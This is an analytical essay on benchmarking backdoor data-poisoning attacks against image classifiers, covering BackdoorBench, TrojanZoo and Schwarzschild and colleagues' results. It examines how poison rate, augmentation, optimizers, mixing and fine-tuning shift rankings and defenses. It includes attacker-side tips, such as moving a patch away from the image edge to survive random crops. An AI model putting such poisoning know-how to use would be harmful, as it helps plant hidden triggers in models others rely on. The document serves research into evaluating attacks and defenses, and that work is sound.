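Feng and colleagues compared Eminence with its rivals at 0.01%, a tenth of the lowest rate in BackdoorBench, which would be five images on CIFAR-10. In BackdoorBench, LC, SSBA, BadNets and WaNet all had an ASR below 5% on PreAct-ResNet18 even with 50 poisoned images, and only Blended passed 50%. Most of the benchmark's attacks would therefore probably fail at 0.01% under the same training procedure.

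A comparison at such a low rate shows which attacks need the fewest poisoned images, which is useful if an attacker can insert only a handful. It gives little information about the order at 1% or 5%, where the other attacks also work.

BackdoorBench does support one of Feng and colleagues' weaker results for BadNets, that it needs a 7% poison rate to pass 90%. In BackdoorBench, BadNets passes 90% at a poison rate somewhere between 5% and 10% on PreAct-ResNet18, and reaches only 89.68% at a 10% poison rate on DenseNet-161. The Eminence paper is therefore not alone in reporting weak results for BadNets.

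### The limit on clean-label attacks

If a dataset has $K$ classes of equal size, a clean-label attack at a poison rate of $\rho$ alters a share $\rho K$ of the target class, which can't exceed 1:

| Share of the target class altered | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 50% | 100% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Tiny ImageNet | 20% | 100% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
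| ImageNet | About 100% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

GTSRB's classes differ in size, so its limit depends on the target class. BackdoorBench always targets class 0, which in GTSRB is the 20 km/h sign. That class has only 210 of the 39,209 training images, so the limit is about 0.5%.

Wu and colleagues note that LC and SIG must poison fewer images than the target class contains, so they may not apply at high poison rates. They still ran both attacks on CIFAR-10 at 10%, which puts the trigger on every training image in the target class, airplane.

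At a 10% poison rate, LC poisons every image in the target class, so the network can learn to associate the trigger with the label "airplane" without learning anything about airplanes. On DenseNet-161, raising the rate from 5% to 10% increased LC's ASR from 13.72% to 78.06% and reduced clean accuracy from 85.48% to 78.68%. On VGG-19, ASR rose from 43.06% to 97.46% and clean accuracy fell from 89.08% to 82.21%. LC's ASR exceeds 50% on these two networks only when the whole class is poisoned.

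A ranking that requires clean accuracy to stay close to normal should exclude the 10% results for LC and SIG. Excluding them removes LC's tie for first place on PreAct-ResNet18 and its narrow lead over BadNets on VGG-19. LC still leads BadNets on PreAct-ResNet18 at 1% and 5%, because it lost almost no clean accuracy at those rates.

### When more poison makes a backdoor easier to remove

Fine-tuning on clean images gives a very different curve. For PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the table shows the model's clean accuracy before fine-tuning and the ASR after it.

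| Attack | ASR after fine-tuning, 1% | 5% | 10% | Clean accuracy before, 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 91.96% | 98.78% | 96.11% | 93.67% | 93.47% |
| SIG | 88.17% | 96.42% | 2.37% | 93.64% | 84.48% |
| LC | 87.16% | 96.34% | 11.34% | 93.29% | 84.59% |
| LF | 82.54% | 93.62% | 78.44% | 93.35% | 93.19% |
| Input-aware | 77.68% | 89.34% | 1.72% | 91.52% | 90.67% |
| SSBA | 61.32% | 87.46% | 74.79% | 93.27% | 92.88% |
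| WaNet | 0.68% | 31.32% | 17.10% | 91.76% | 91.25% |
| BadNets | 10.36% | 4.49% | 1.48% | 92.64% | 91.32% |

The ranking of the eight attacks changes little between poison rates of 5% and 10% without a defense (tau = 0.91), but changes much more after fine-tuning (tau = 0.36). Raising the rate from 5% to 10% makes all eight attacks stronger without a defense but weaker after fine-tuning.

The reversal is even larger after fine-pruning. LC led BadNets by 79 points at a 5% poison rate but trailed it by 57 points at 10%.

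Wu and colleagues explain the drop by how well the network fits clean data, which their 2024 version calls one possible reason. For LC, the backdoored model's accuracy on the clean images used for fine-tuning was 99% at a 5% poison rate and 92% at 10%. On this explanation, a model that already gets these images right has little to learn from them, so fine-tuning barely changes its weights and the backdoor survives, whereas a less accurate model changes more and loses the backdoor. Fine-tuning also changed the activity of the network's units on triggered images much more at the 10% rate.

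The fall from 99% to 92% may result from the clean-label limit. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the high poison rate in general, so this is an inference. The fine-tuning set has 2,500 images, which gives about 25 errors at 99% and about 200 at 92%. A random set of that size contains about 250 airplanes, and a network trained without any trigger-free airplanes could easily make the extra 175 errors on airplanes alone.

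The clean accuracies in the table support this. Raising the poison rate from 5% to 10% lowered clean accuracy by about nine points each for LC and SIG, and by at most 1.4 points for the dirty-label attacks. Fine-tuning then raised the clean accuracy of the LC and SIG models by about six points, as one would expect if it taught them to recognize ordinary airplanes again.

But a lack of clean airplane images can't explain every drop. Input-aware isn't a clean-label attack, and it lost less than a point of clean accuracy between 5% and 10% poisoning, yet its ASR after fine-tuning fell from 89.34% to 1.72%. SIG on VGG-19 doesn't fit this explanation either. It also poisoned the whole class and lowered clean accuracy by almost nine points, but its ASR after fine-tuning rose from 88.24% to 98.16%.

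The rise and fall is also much less common on other architectures than on PreAct-ResNet18. Across VGG-19, MobileNetV3-Large and DenseNet-161, ASR after fine-tuning fell in only 10 of 24 cases when the poison rate rose from 5% to 10%. Wu and colleagues note a similar difference between architectures for NAD, which also relies on fine-tuning. After NAD, the ASR of BadNets kept rising with the poison rate on DenseNet-161, but on VGG-19 it fell from 74.51% at 5% poison to 38.17% at 10%.

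### Defenses that look for the backdoor

ASR after Neural Cleanse also drops on PreAct-ResNet18, but the cause seems to differ from that for fine-tuning, although Wu and colleagues group the two defenses together. At a 5% poison rate, five attacks had the same ASR before and after the defense, so Neural Cleanse probably found no trigger and repaired nothing. At 10%, only Blended and SIG had an unchanged ASR. The models attacked with LF, Input-aware and WaNet went from unrepaired to repaired, and LF's ASR after the defense fell from 98.03% to 1.41%. A different random seed could change which attacks survive.

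ABL depends even more on whether the images it isolates are poisoned. It isolates the 1% of training images that the model learns fastest, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10. When Wu and colleagues tested it against LC at a 5% poison rate, none of the 500 were poisoned, and LC's ASR after the defense was 99.37%. At 10%, all 500 were poisoned and the ASR fell to zero.

Finding no poisoned images is worse than chance, since 500 images picked at random at a 5% poison rate would include about 25. The network must have been learning LC's poisoned images more slowly than many clean ones, which makes sense because LC distorts them to make them hard to classify. At 10%, every training image labeled "airplane" has the trigger, so the network can learn the whole class from the trigger alone. That may be why the poisoned images become the easiest to learn, though Wu and colleagues don't test this.

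Among the other attacks at a 5% poison rate, LF, WaNet and Input-aware kept ASRs above 92% after ABL, while the ASRs of BadNets, Blended, SIG and SSBA fell to almost zero. At 10%, Input-aware was the only one of these attacks to keep a high ASR.

At the lowest poison rates, the training set has fewer poisoned images than the 500 that ABL isolates. At least 450 of those 500 must be clean at a 0.1% rate, and at least half at 0.5%. ABL can appear to strengthen a backdoor at these rates. WaNet's ASR at 0.5% was 1.12% without a defense and 75.28% with ABL. However, the model trained with ABL had a clean accuracy of only 42.48%, so it may have been predicting the target class far too often.

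Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) removes units that make the network misclassify images when slightly perturbed, on the theory that these units carry the backdoor. Wu and colleagues report that it removed 328 units from the SIG model at a 5% poison rate and 466 at 10%, and they suggest that a stronger backdoor makes the units easier to identify. But SIG's ASR after ANP had already fallen from 23.63% at a 1% poison rate to 0.21% at 5%, so removing 138 more units at 10% could hardly lower it further. The pattern is clearer for Blended, whose ASR after ANP peaked at 53.54% at a 0.5% poison rate and then fell steadily to 2.19% at 10%.

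With defenses that filter the training data and then retrain, ASR tends instead to rise with the poison rate. Wu and colleagues suggest that these defenses miss more poisoned images when there are more to find. On CIFAR-10, a filter that catches 80% of poisoned images would leave 100 at a 1% poison rate, too few for most attacks to work. At 10%, it would leave 1,000, and most attacks work well on PreAct-ResNet18 with 500.

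Activation clustering has a further problem at high poison rates because it splits the images labeled as the target class into two groups, by how the network represents them, and discards the smaller group. A dirty-label attack at 10% adds nearly as many poisoned images to the airplane class as there are real airplanes, so the smaller group is no longer reliably the poisoned one. On PreAct-ResNet18, this defense left BadNets with an ASR of 27.18% at a 1% poison rate and 86.23% at 10%. LC's ASR rose from 12.12% at 1% to 97.29% at 5%, where half of the target class is poisoned and neither group is clearly smaller.

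## Whether the order changes with the training recipe

At the same poison rate on CIFAR-10, BadNets scored about 50% in BackdoorBench and almost 100% in the paper that introduced DSA. The difference could be due to the training recipe or the details of the trigger. These are hard to separate because the recipe can change the trigger before it reaches the network.

### What crops and flips do to a trigger

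People who train networks on small photographs usually alter the images at random each time they feed them to the network. A common recipe for CIFAR-10, included in the Olympus library of machine-learning baselines, pads each side of the image by 4 pixels, crops a random 32×32 piece from the resulting 40×40 image, and flips some of the crops left to right.

This is bad for a patch at the edge of the image. In BackdoorBench, the BadNets patch is a white 3×3 square in the lower right corner, and Wu and colleagues specify that it has no margin. A crop can start at nine heights and nine horizontal positions, which makes 81 possible crops. Only five positions in each direction leave the patch whole, so it survives intact in 25 of the 81. The same count for other sizes gives:

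| Patch in the corner | Whole patch left | Part of it left | Nothing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 30.9% | 0% | 69.1% |
| 3×3 | 30.9% | 29.6% | 39.5% |
| 5×5 | 30.9% | 69.1% | 0% |

With 500 poisoned images, about 198 would show no trigger in an average epoch. The network would train on an ordinary cat labeled "airplane", for example, and learn nothing about the patch from it. Cropping would never remove any part of a patch at least 4 pixels from every edge.

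The same crops remove much less of a pattern that covers the whole image. They keep 87% of its area on average and 77% at worst, but also shift it by up to 4 pixels. SIG's six waves are each about 5 pixels wide, so a shift of less than 3 pixels turns bright stripes into dark ones. A convolutional network can still learn to detect the stripes wherever they fall. Flips matter less for both kinds of trigger because they don't remove anything. They move a corner patch to the opposite corner half the time and mirror an overlay.

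Two other kinds of augmentation combine pairs of images. Mixup averages two images and their labels. If $w$ is the weight of image $a$,

$$\tilde{x} = w x_a + (1-w) x_b, \qquad \tilde{y} = w y_a + (1-w) y_b$$

When mixup gives a poisoned image a weight of $w = 0.7$, an opaque patch becomes 30% transparent, and a Blended overlay drops from 20% strength to 14%. The patch is still easy to see, while the overlay was already faint. Mixup might therefore favor the patch, whereas random crops should favor the overlay.

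CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into the same place in another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. When the trigger is a whole-image pattern, its share of the combined image matches the share of the target label. A small patch, however, is usually either fully present or fully absent. If a clean rectangle covers a tenth of a poisoned image, including the corner with the patch, the label is still 90% "airplane", the target class, but the trigger is gone. CutMix should therefore make the link between trigger and target label less consistent for a patch than for a whole-image pattern.

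These are predictions based on how the methods work. Testing them would require training on the same poisoned images with and without each kind of augmentation, and neither TrojanZoo nor BackdoorBench reports that comparison.

### Whether BackdoorBench used augmentation

The BackdoorBench papers seem to contradict each other on whether training included augmentation. In the 2022 version, Wu and colleagues say they used basic training without extra tricks such as augmentation. In the 2024 version, they find that the network learns BadNets' poisoned images unusually slowly, and suggest that the patch is too small to withstand the augmentation during training.

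Neither the supplement's table of training settings nor the BackdoorBench README mentions augmentation. The results suggest that training used crops and flips, at least on CIFAR-10.

PreAct-ResNet18's clean accuracy of 93.90% on CIFAR-10 suggests that it was trained with crops or flips, since similar networks usually score several points lower without them.

In the test with the BadNets patch in different corners, the CIFAR-10 results were consistent with training on left-right flips but the CIFAR-100 results weren't, so the recipe may have included flips only for CIFAR-10.

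Cropping would also help explain why the loss curves differ. In the 2022 supplement, at a 10% poison rate, the loss fell faster on triggered test images than on clean ones for all five attacks examined, including BadNets. The 2024 paper plots the loss on training images, where it fell more slowly on BadNets' poisoned images than on clean ones. Triggered test images always carry the whole patch. If crops often removed it from the training images, the network could learn the trigger quickly and still fail to predict the assigned label for many poisoned training images.

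So Wu and colleagues probably used augmentation, and may have counted crops and flips as part of basic training. That would put BadNets at a disadvantage against Blended. It might also partly explain why BadNets' ASR rose from 64.61% with one pixel to 97.87% with a 5×5 patch, which no crop can remove completely. But a one-pixel trigger reached 92.25% on GTSRB. If the crops were the same there, losing the trigger in two-thirds of the views did little to lower ASR at that poison rate.

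Random crops cutting off the edge patch are also a plausible cause of BadNets' low score at 0.5%. Moving the patch 4 pixels inward, with everything else unchanged, would be a simple way to test this.

### Optimizers and schedules

All three of the benchmarks in the next table train with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. They differ in almost everything else. (Weight decay pulls the weights slightly toward zero at every step.)

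| Recipe on CIFAR-10 | TrojanZoo | BackdoorBench, 2022 | *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Trained clean network | Random | Random |
| Epochs | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | Falls along a cosine curve | 0.1, divided by 10 after epochs 100 and 150 |
| Weight decay | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |

Neither TrojanZoo nor BackdoorBench changes the optimizer while keeping the attacks the same, so their results can't show whether it affects the order.

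There are reasons to expect the training recipe to have some effect. Wu and colleagues measured gradients during training and found that poisoned images produce larger gradients than clean ones, and in a more consistent direction, because they all share one label. At a poison rate of 0.1%, there are too few poisoned images to dominate the updates. An optimizer such as Adam rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, which could change how much these large but rare gradients affect the weights. It is unclear whether that would help some attacks more than others.

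BackdoorBench's learning rate schedules may have affected its ranking. Most attacks use a cosine schedule that brings the learning rate close to zero by the last epoch. For Input-aware and WaNet, the supplement lists a schedule that lowers the classifier's learning rate at epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400, but the only training length it gives for CIFAR-10 is 100 epochs. If these two attacks also ran for 100 epochs, the classifier's learning rate never fell during training.

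A network trained on a schedule meant for a much longer run tends to finish with less settled weights and lower accuracy. On PreAct-ResNet18 at a 5% poison rate, Input-aware and WaNet had the lowest clean accuracies of the eight attacks, at 91.52% and 91.76%. The attacks themselves could have caused that, but the schedule might explain part of WaNet's poor record and some of Input-aware's erratic scores.

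### Backdoor and triggerless attacks under one recipe

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known test of how poisoning depends on the training recipe. It compares poisoning attacks whose inventors had tested them under very different conditions. Two of the attacks are backdoors: LC, which the paper calls the clean-label backdoor, and the hidden trigger backdoor (HTBD). HTBD alters images of one class so that the network represents them like patched images of another class, but the patch does not appear in the training data.

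The rest are triggerless attacks, which make the network misclassify one chosen test image without altering it. Their success rates aren't ASRs in the backdoor sense.

The researchers first recreated an experiment from each original paper, then changed one part of it at a time. Each trial used randomly chosen images and classes and counted as one success or failure, and each success rate came from 100 trials.

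The original papers on Feature Collision and Convex Polytope, two triggerless attacks, tested them only on networks pretrained with Adam. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that networks trained with SGD were much harder to poison with these attacks. The original experiments on LC and HTBD used SGD, so this result doesn't show how changing the optimizer would affect backdoors.

Augmentation greatly weakened all four attacks. Feature Collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51%, and Convex Polytope's fell from 88% to 19%. The order stayed the same, but the gap between these two grew from 4 points, which was no larger than its standard error, to 32. Augmentation can therefore separate two attacks that look equally good without it, although neither of these attacks uses a trigger that cropping could remove.

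Schwarzschild and colleagues also built a common benchmark in which every attack faces the same recipe, with crops and flips, and may change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. These are the results for the two backdoor attacks:

| Experiment | LC | HTBD |
|---|---|---|
| Recreated original, CIFAR-10 | 86% | 69% |
| Common benchmark, CIFAR-10, pretrained network known to the attacker | 5.0% | 10.0% |
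| Common benchmark, CIFAR-10, pretrained network unknown to the attacker | 6.5% | 9.5% |
| Common benchmark, CIFAR-10, from scratch | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Common benchmark, Tiny ImageNet, from scratch | 0% | 0% |

LC leads HTBD by 17 points in the first row and trails it in the next three, but this is weak evidence that the order reverses. HTBD's largest lead, 5 points, is only about 1.3 times its standard error, and both attacks had nearly failed. LC's lead doesn't come from a fair comparison, because the recreated LC and HTBD experiments differed in network, number of poisoned images and patch size (3×3 for LC and 8×8 for HTBD).

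The recipe probably isn't the main reason that LC collapsed. With the same number of poisoned images, 500, LC reached 90.63% on PreAct-ResNet18 in BackdoorBench, which probably also used crops and flips. But LC's patch is clearly visible in BackdoorBench, while the common benchmark applies its 8-level limit to the patched training images too. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that the attacks are hard to rank because the strongest in one setting isn't the strongest in another. That conclusion is based mainly on the triggerless attacks, which have the highest success rate in every test of the common benchmark except one. The exception is CIFAR-10 with a pretrained network unknown to the attacker, where HTBD succeeds 9.5% of the time and the best triggerless attack, Bullseye Polytope, 8.5%.

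### How the attacker mixes triggered and clean images

An attacker who runs the training also decides how to include triggered images in it. Pang and colleagues compared three methods. Dataset-level mixing shuffles triggered images into the training set. Batch-level mixing adds some to every batch, the small group of images used for each update. Loss-level mixing calculates the average loss on triggered and clean images separately and adds the two, with a weight of 0.01 on the triggered loss.

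| Attack | Dataset-level | Batch-level | Loss-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Backdoor | 99.6% | 100.0% | 33.6% |
| IMC | 92.0% | 100.0% | 96.5% |
| TrojanNN | 72.2% | 91.5% | 22.9% |
| BadNets | 59.3% | 72.4% | 21.6% |
| Reflection | 46.2% | 79.2% | 18.1% |

(The trigger's transparency was probably 0.8, not 0 as the caption has it.)

In TrojanZoo, changing only the training recipe reverses the order of IMC and Latent Backdoor. Latent Backdoor leads by 7.6 points with dataset-level mixing, IMC leads by 62.9 points with loss-level mixing, and the two tie with batch-level mixing. With ten networks per score, both leads would be more than twice their standard errors as long as scores vary by less than about 8 points between networks, which makes this one of the better-supported reversals in the paper.

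Pang and colleagues explain the low loss-level scores by the size of the updates. If $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight on the triggered images, each step changes the network's weights by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{clean}} - \eta\lambda\,\nabla L_{\text{triggered}}$$

With their default learning rate of 0.01, the triggered images get an effective rate of only 0.0001.

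This can't be the full explanation. If 1% of a shuffled training set carries the trigger, the average update is

$$-\eta\,(0.99\,\nabla L_{\text{clean}} + 0.01\,\nabla L_{\text{triggered}})$$

which gives the triggered images almost the same small weight. Yet BadNets scored 59.3% with dataset-level mixing and 21.6% with loss-level mixing.

They attribute the weakness of dataset-level mixing to variation in the number of triggered images per batch. At a 1% poison rate and 128 images per batch, about 28% of batches would contain none. But loss-level mixing has no such variation, so by this explanation it should do well. Something else must differ between the methods, perhaps how the network normalizes a batch containing only triggered images.

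IMC may cope with loss-level mixing because it adjusts the trigger as well as the network's weights. When triggered images barely change the weights, a better trigger can compensate. The other four attacks depend more on retraining the network.

### Starting weights

TrojanZoo's attackers normally retrain a clean network. Pang and colleagues also had them train from random weights:

| Attack | ASR, retraining | ASR, from scratch | Clean accuracy lost, retraining | Clean accuracy lost, from scratch |
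|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMC | 100.0% | 100.0% | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |
| Latent Backdoor | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| TrojanNN | 91.5% | 98.9% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Reflection | 79.2% | 81.2% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| BadNets | 72.4% | 76.9% | 1.3 | 0.7 |

The attacks rank in the same order whether the model is retrained from a clean network or trained from scratch. Pang and colleagues suggest that retraining keeps the search close to the clean network, while random weights may offer a better starting point. The clearest difference is in how much clean accuracy IMC loses. With retraining, the loss is close to the three-point limit, so a ranking that counted clean accuracy would put Latent Backdoor ahead of IMC. With training from scratch, the two are practically equal.

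The pretraining data can also matter. In the original HTBD experiment, the network was pretrained on the same CIFAR-10 images that the victim later used. When Schwarzschild and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 instead, LC and HTBD both did worse than in the attacks' original experiments, though the network had also changed. BackdoorBench used pretrained weights for its vision transformer but not for its PreAct-ResNet18.

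### Fine-tuning by the victim

People who download a network often train it further. Pang and colleagues tested partial tuning, which trains only the final classifier, and full tuning, which trains every layer. Both used the same dataset as the attack.

| Attack | No tuning | Partial tuning | Full tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Backdoor | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.3% |
| IMC | 100.0% | 99.9% | 88.7% |
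| TrojanNN | 91.5% | 89.6% | 27.1% |
| Reflection | 79.2% | 77.0% | 12.4% |
| BadNets | 72.4% | 72.3% | 30.4% |

Partial tuning changes almost nothing, because it leaves the layers that respond to the trigger as they were. Full tuning moves BadNets from last place to third, and Kendall's tau between the rankings in the first and last columns is 0.53.

BadNets now leads TrojanNN by only 3.3 points, about 1.6 times the standard error from the choice of test images alone, so the two could easily be level. TrojanNN had led by 19 points, so it is much clearer that it lost its advantage. BadNets' 18-point lead over Reflection is also too large to be explained by the choice of test images, but whether it is a reversal depends on which of Reflection's two earlier scores is correct.

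Latent Backdoor and IMC survive full tuning best here, but both failed when the victim transferred a network from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, where BadNets kept an ASR of 77.0%. A benchmark needs to test further training on the same data separately from training on new data, because an attack may survive only the first.

### What the attacker can control

The attacker's access determines which of these choices belong to the attack and which belong to the setting:

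| Choice | Attacker who only poisons data | Attacker who trains the network |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | No control | Control |
| Optimizer, learning rate and epochs | No control | Control |
| Mixing within batches or in the loss | No control | Control |
| Starting weights | No control | Control |
| Later fine-tuning | No control | No control |

A victim who shuffles a poisoned dataset is using dataset-level mixing. TrojanZoo's usual scores come from batch-level mixing, so they overstate how well attacks work through data poisoning, by 13 points for BadNets.

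A fair ranking of data-poisoning attacks would fix the triggers before choosing the training recipe, then train the victim models with the same recipe for every attack. The benchmark should repeat this with several common recipes, because random crops may favor overlay triggers and mixup may favor patches, and it should report the worst score as well as the average. Attackers should still be free to prepare for likely recipes. An attacker who expects random crops can move a patch away from the edge of the image, so a benchmark that forces the patch into the corner tests a weaker attack than a competent attacker would use.

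When the attacker trains the network, the training recipe is part of the attack. Each attack should be allowed the schedule and mixing that suit it best, within the same limit on lost clean accuracy and with a similar amount of tuning. The attacker can't control what happens after handing the network over, so the ranking should include scores measured after the victim has fine-tuned it.
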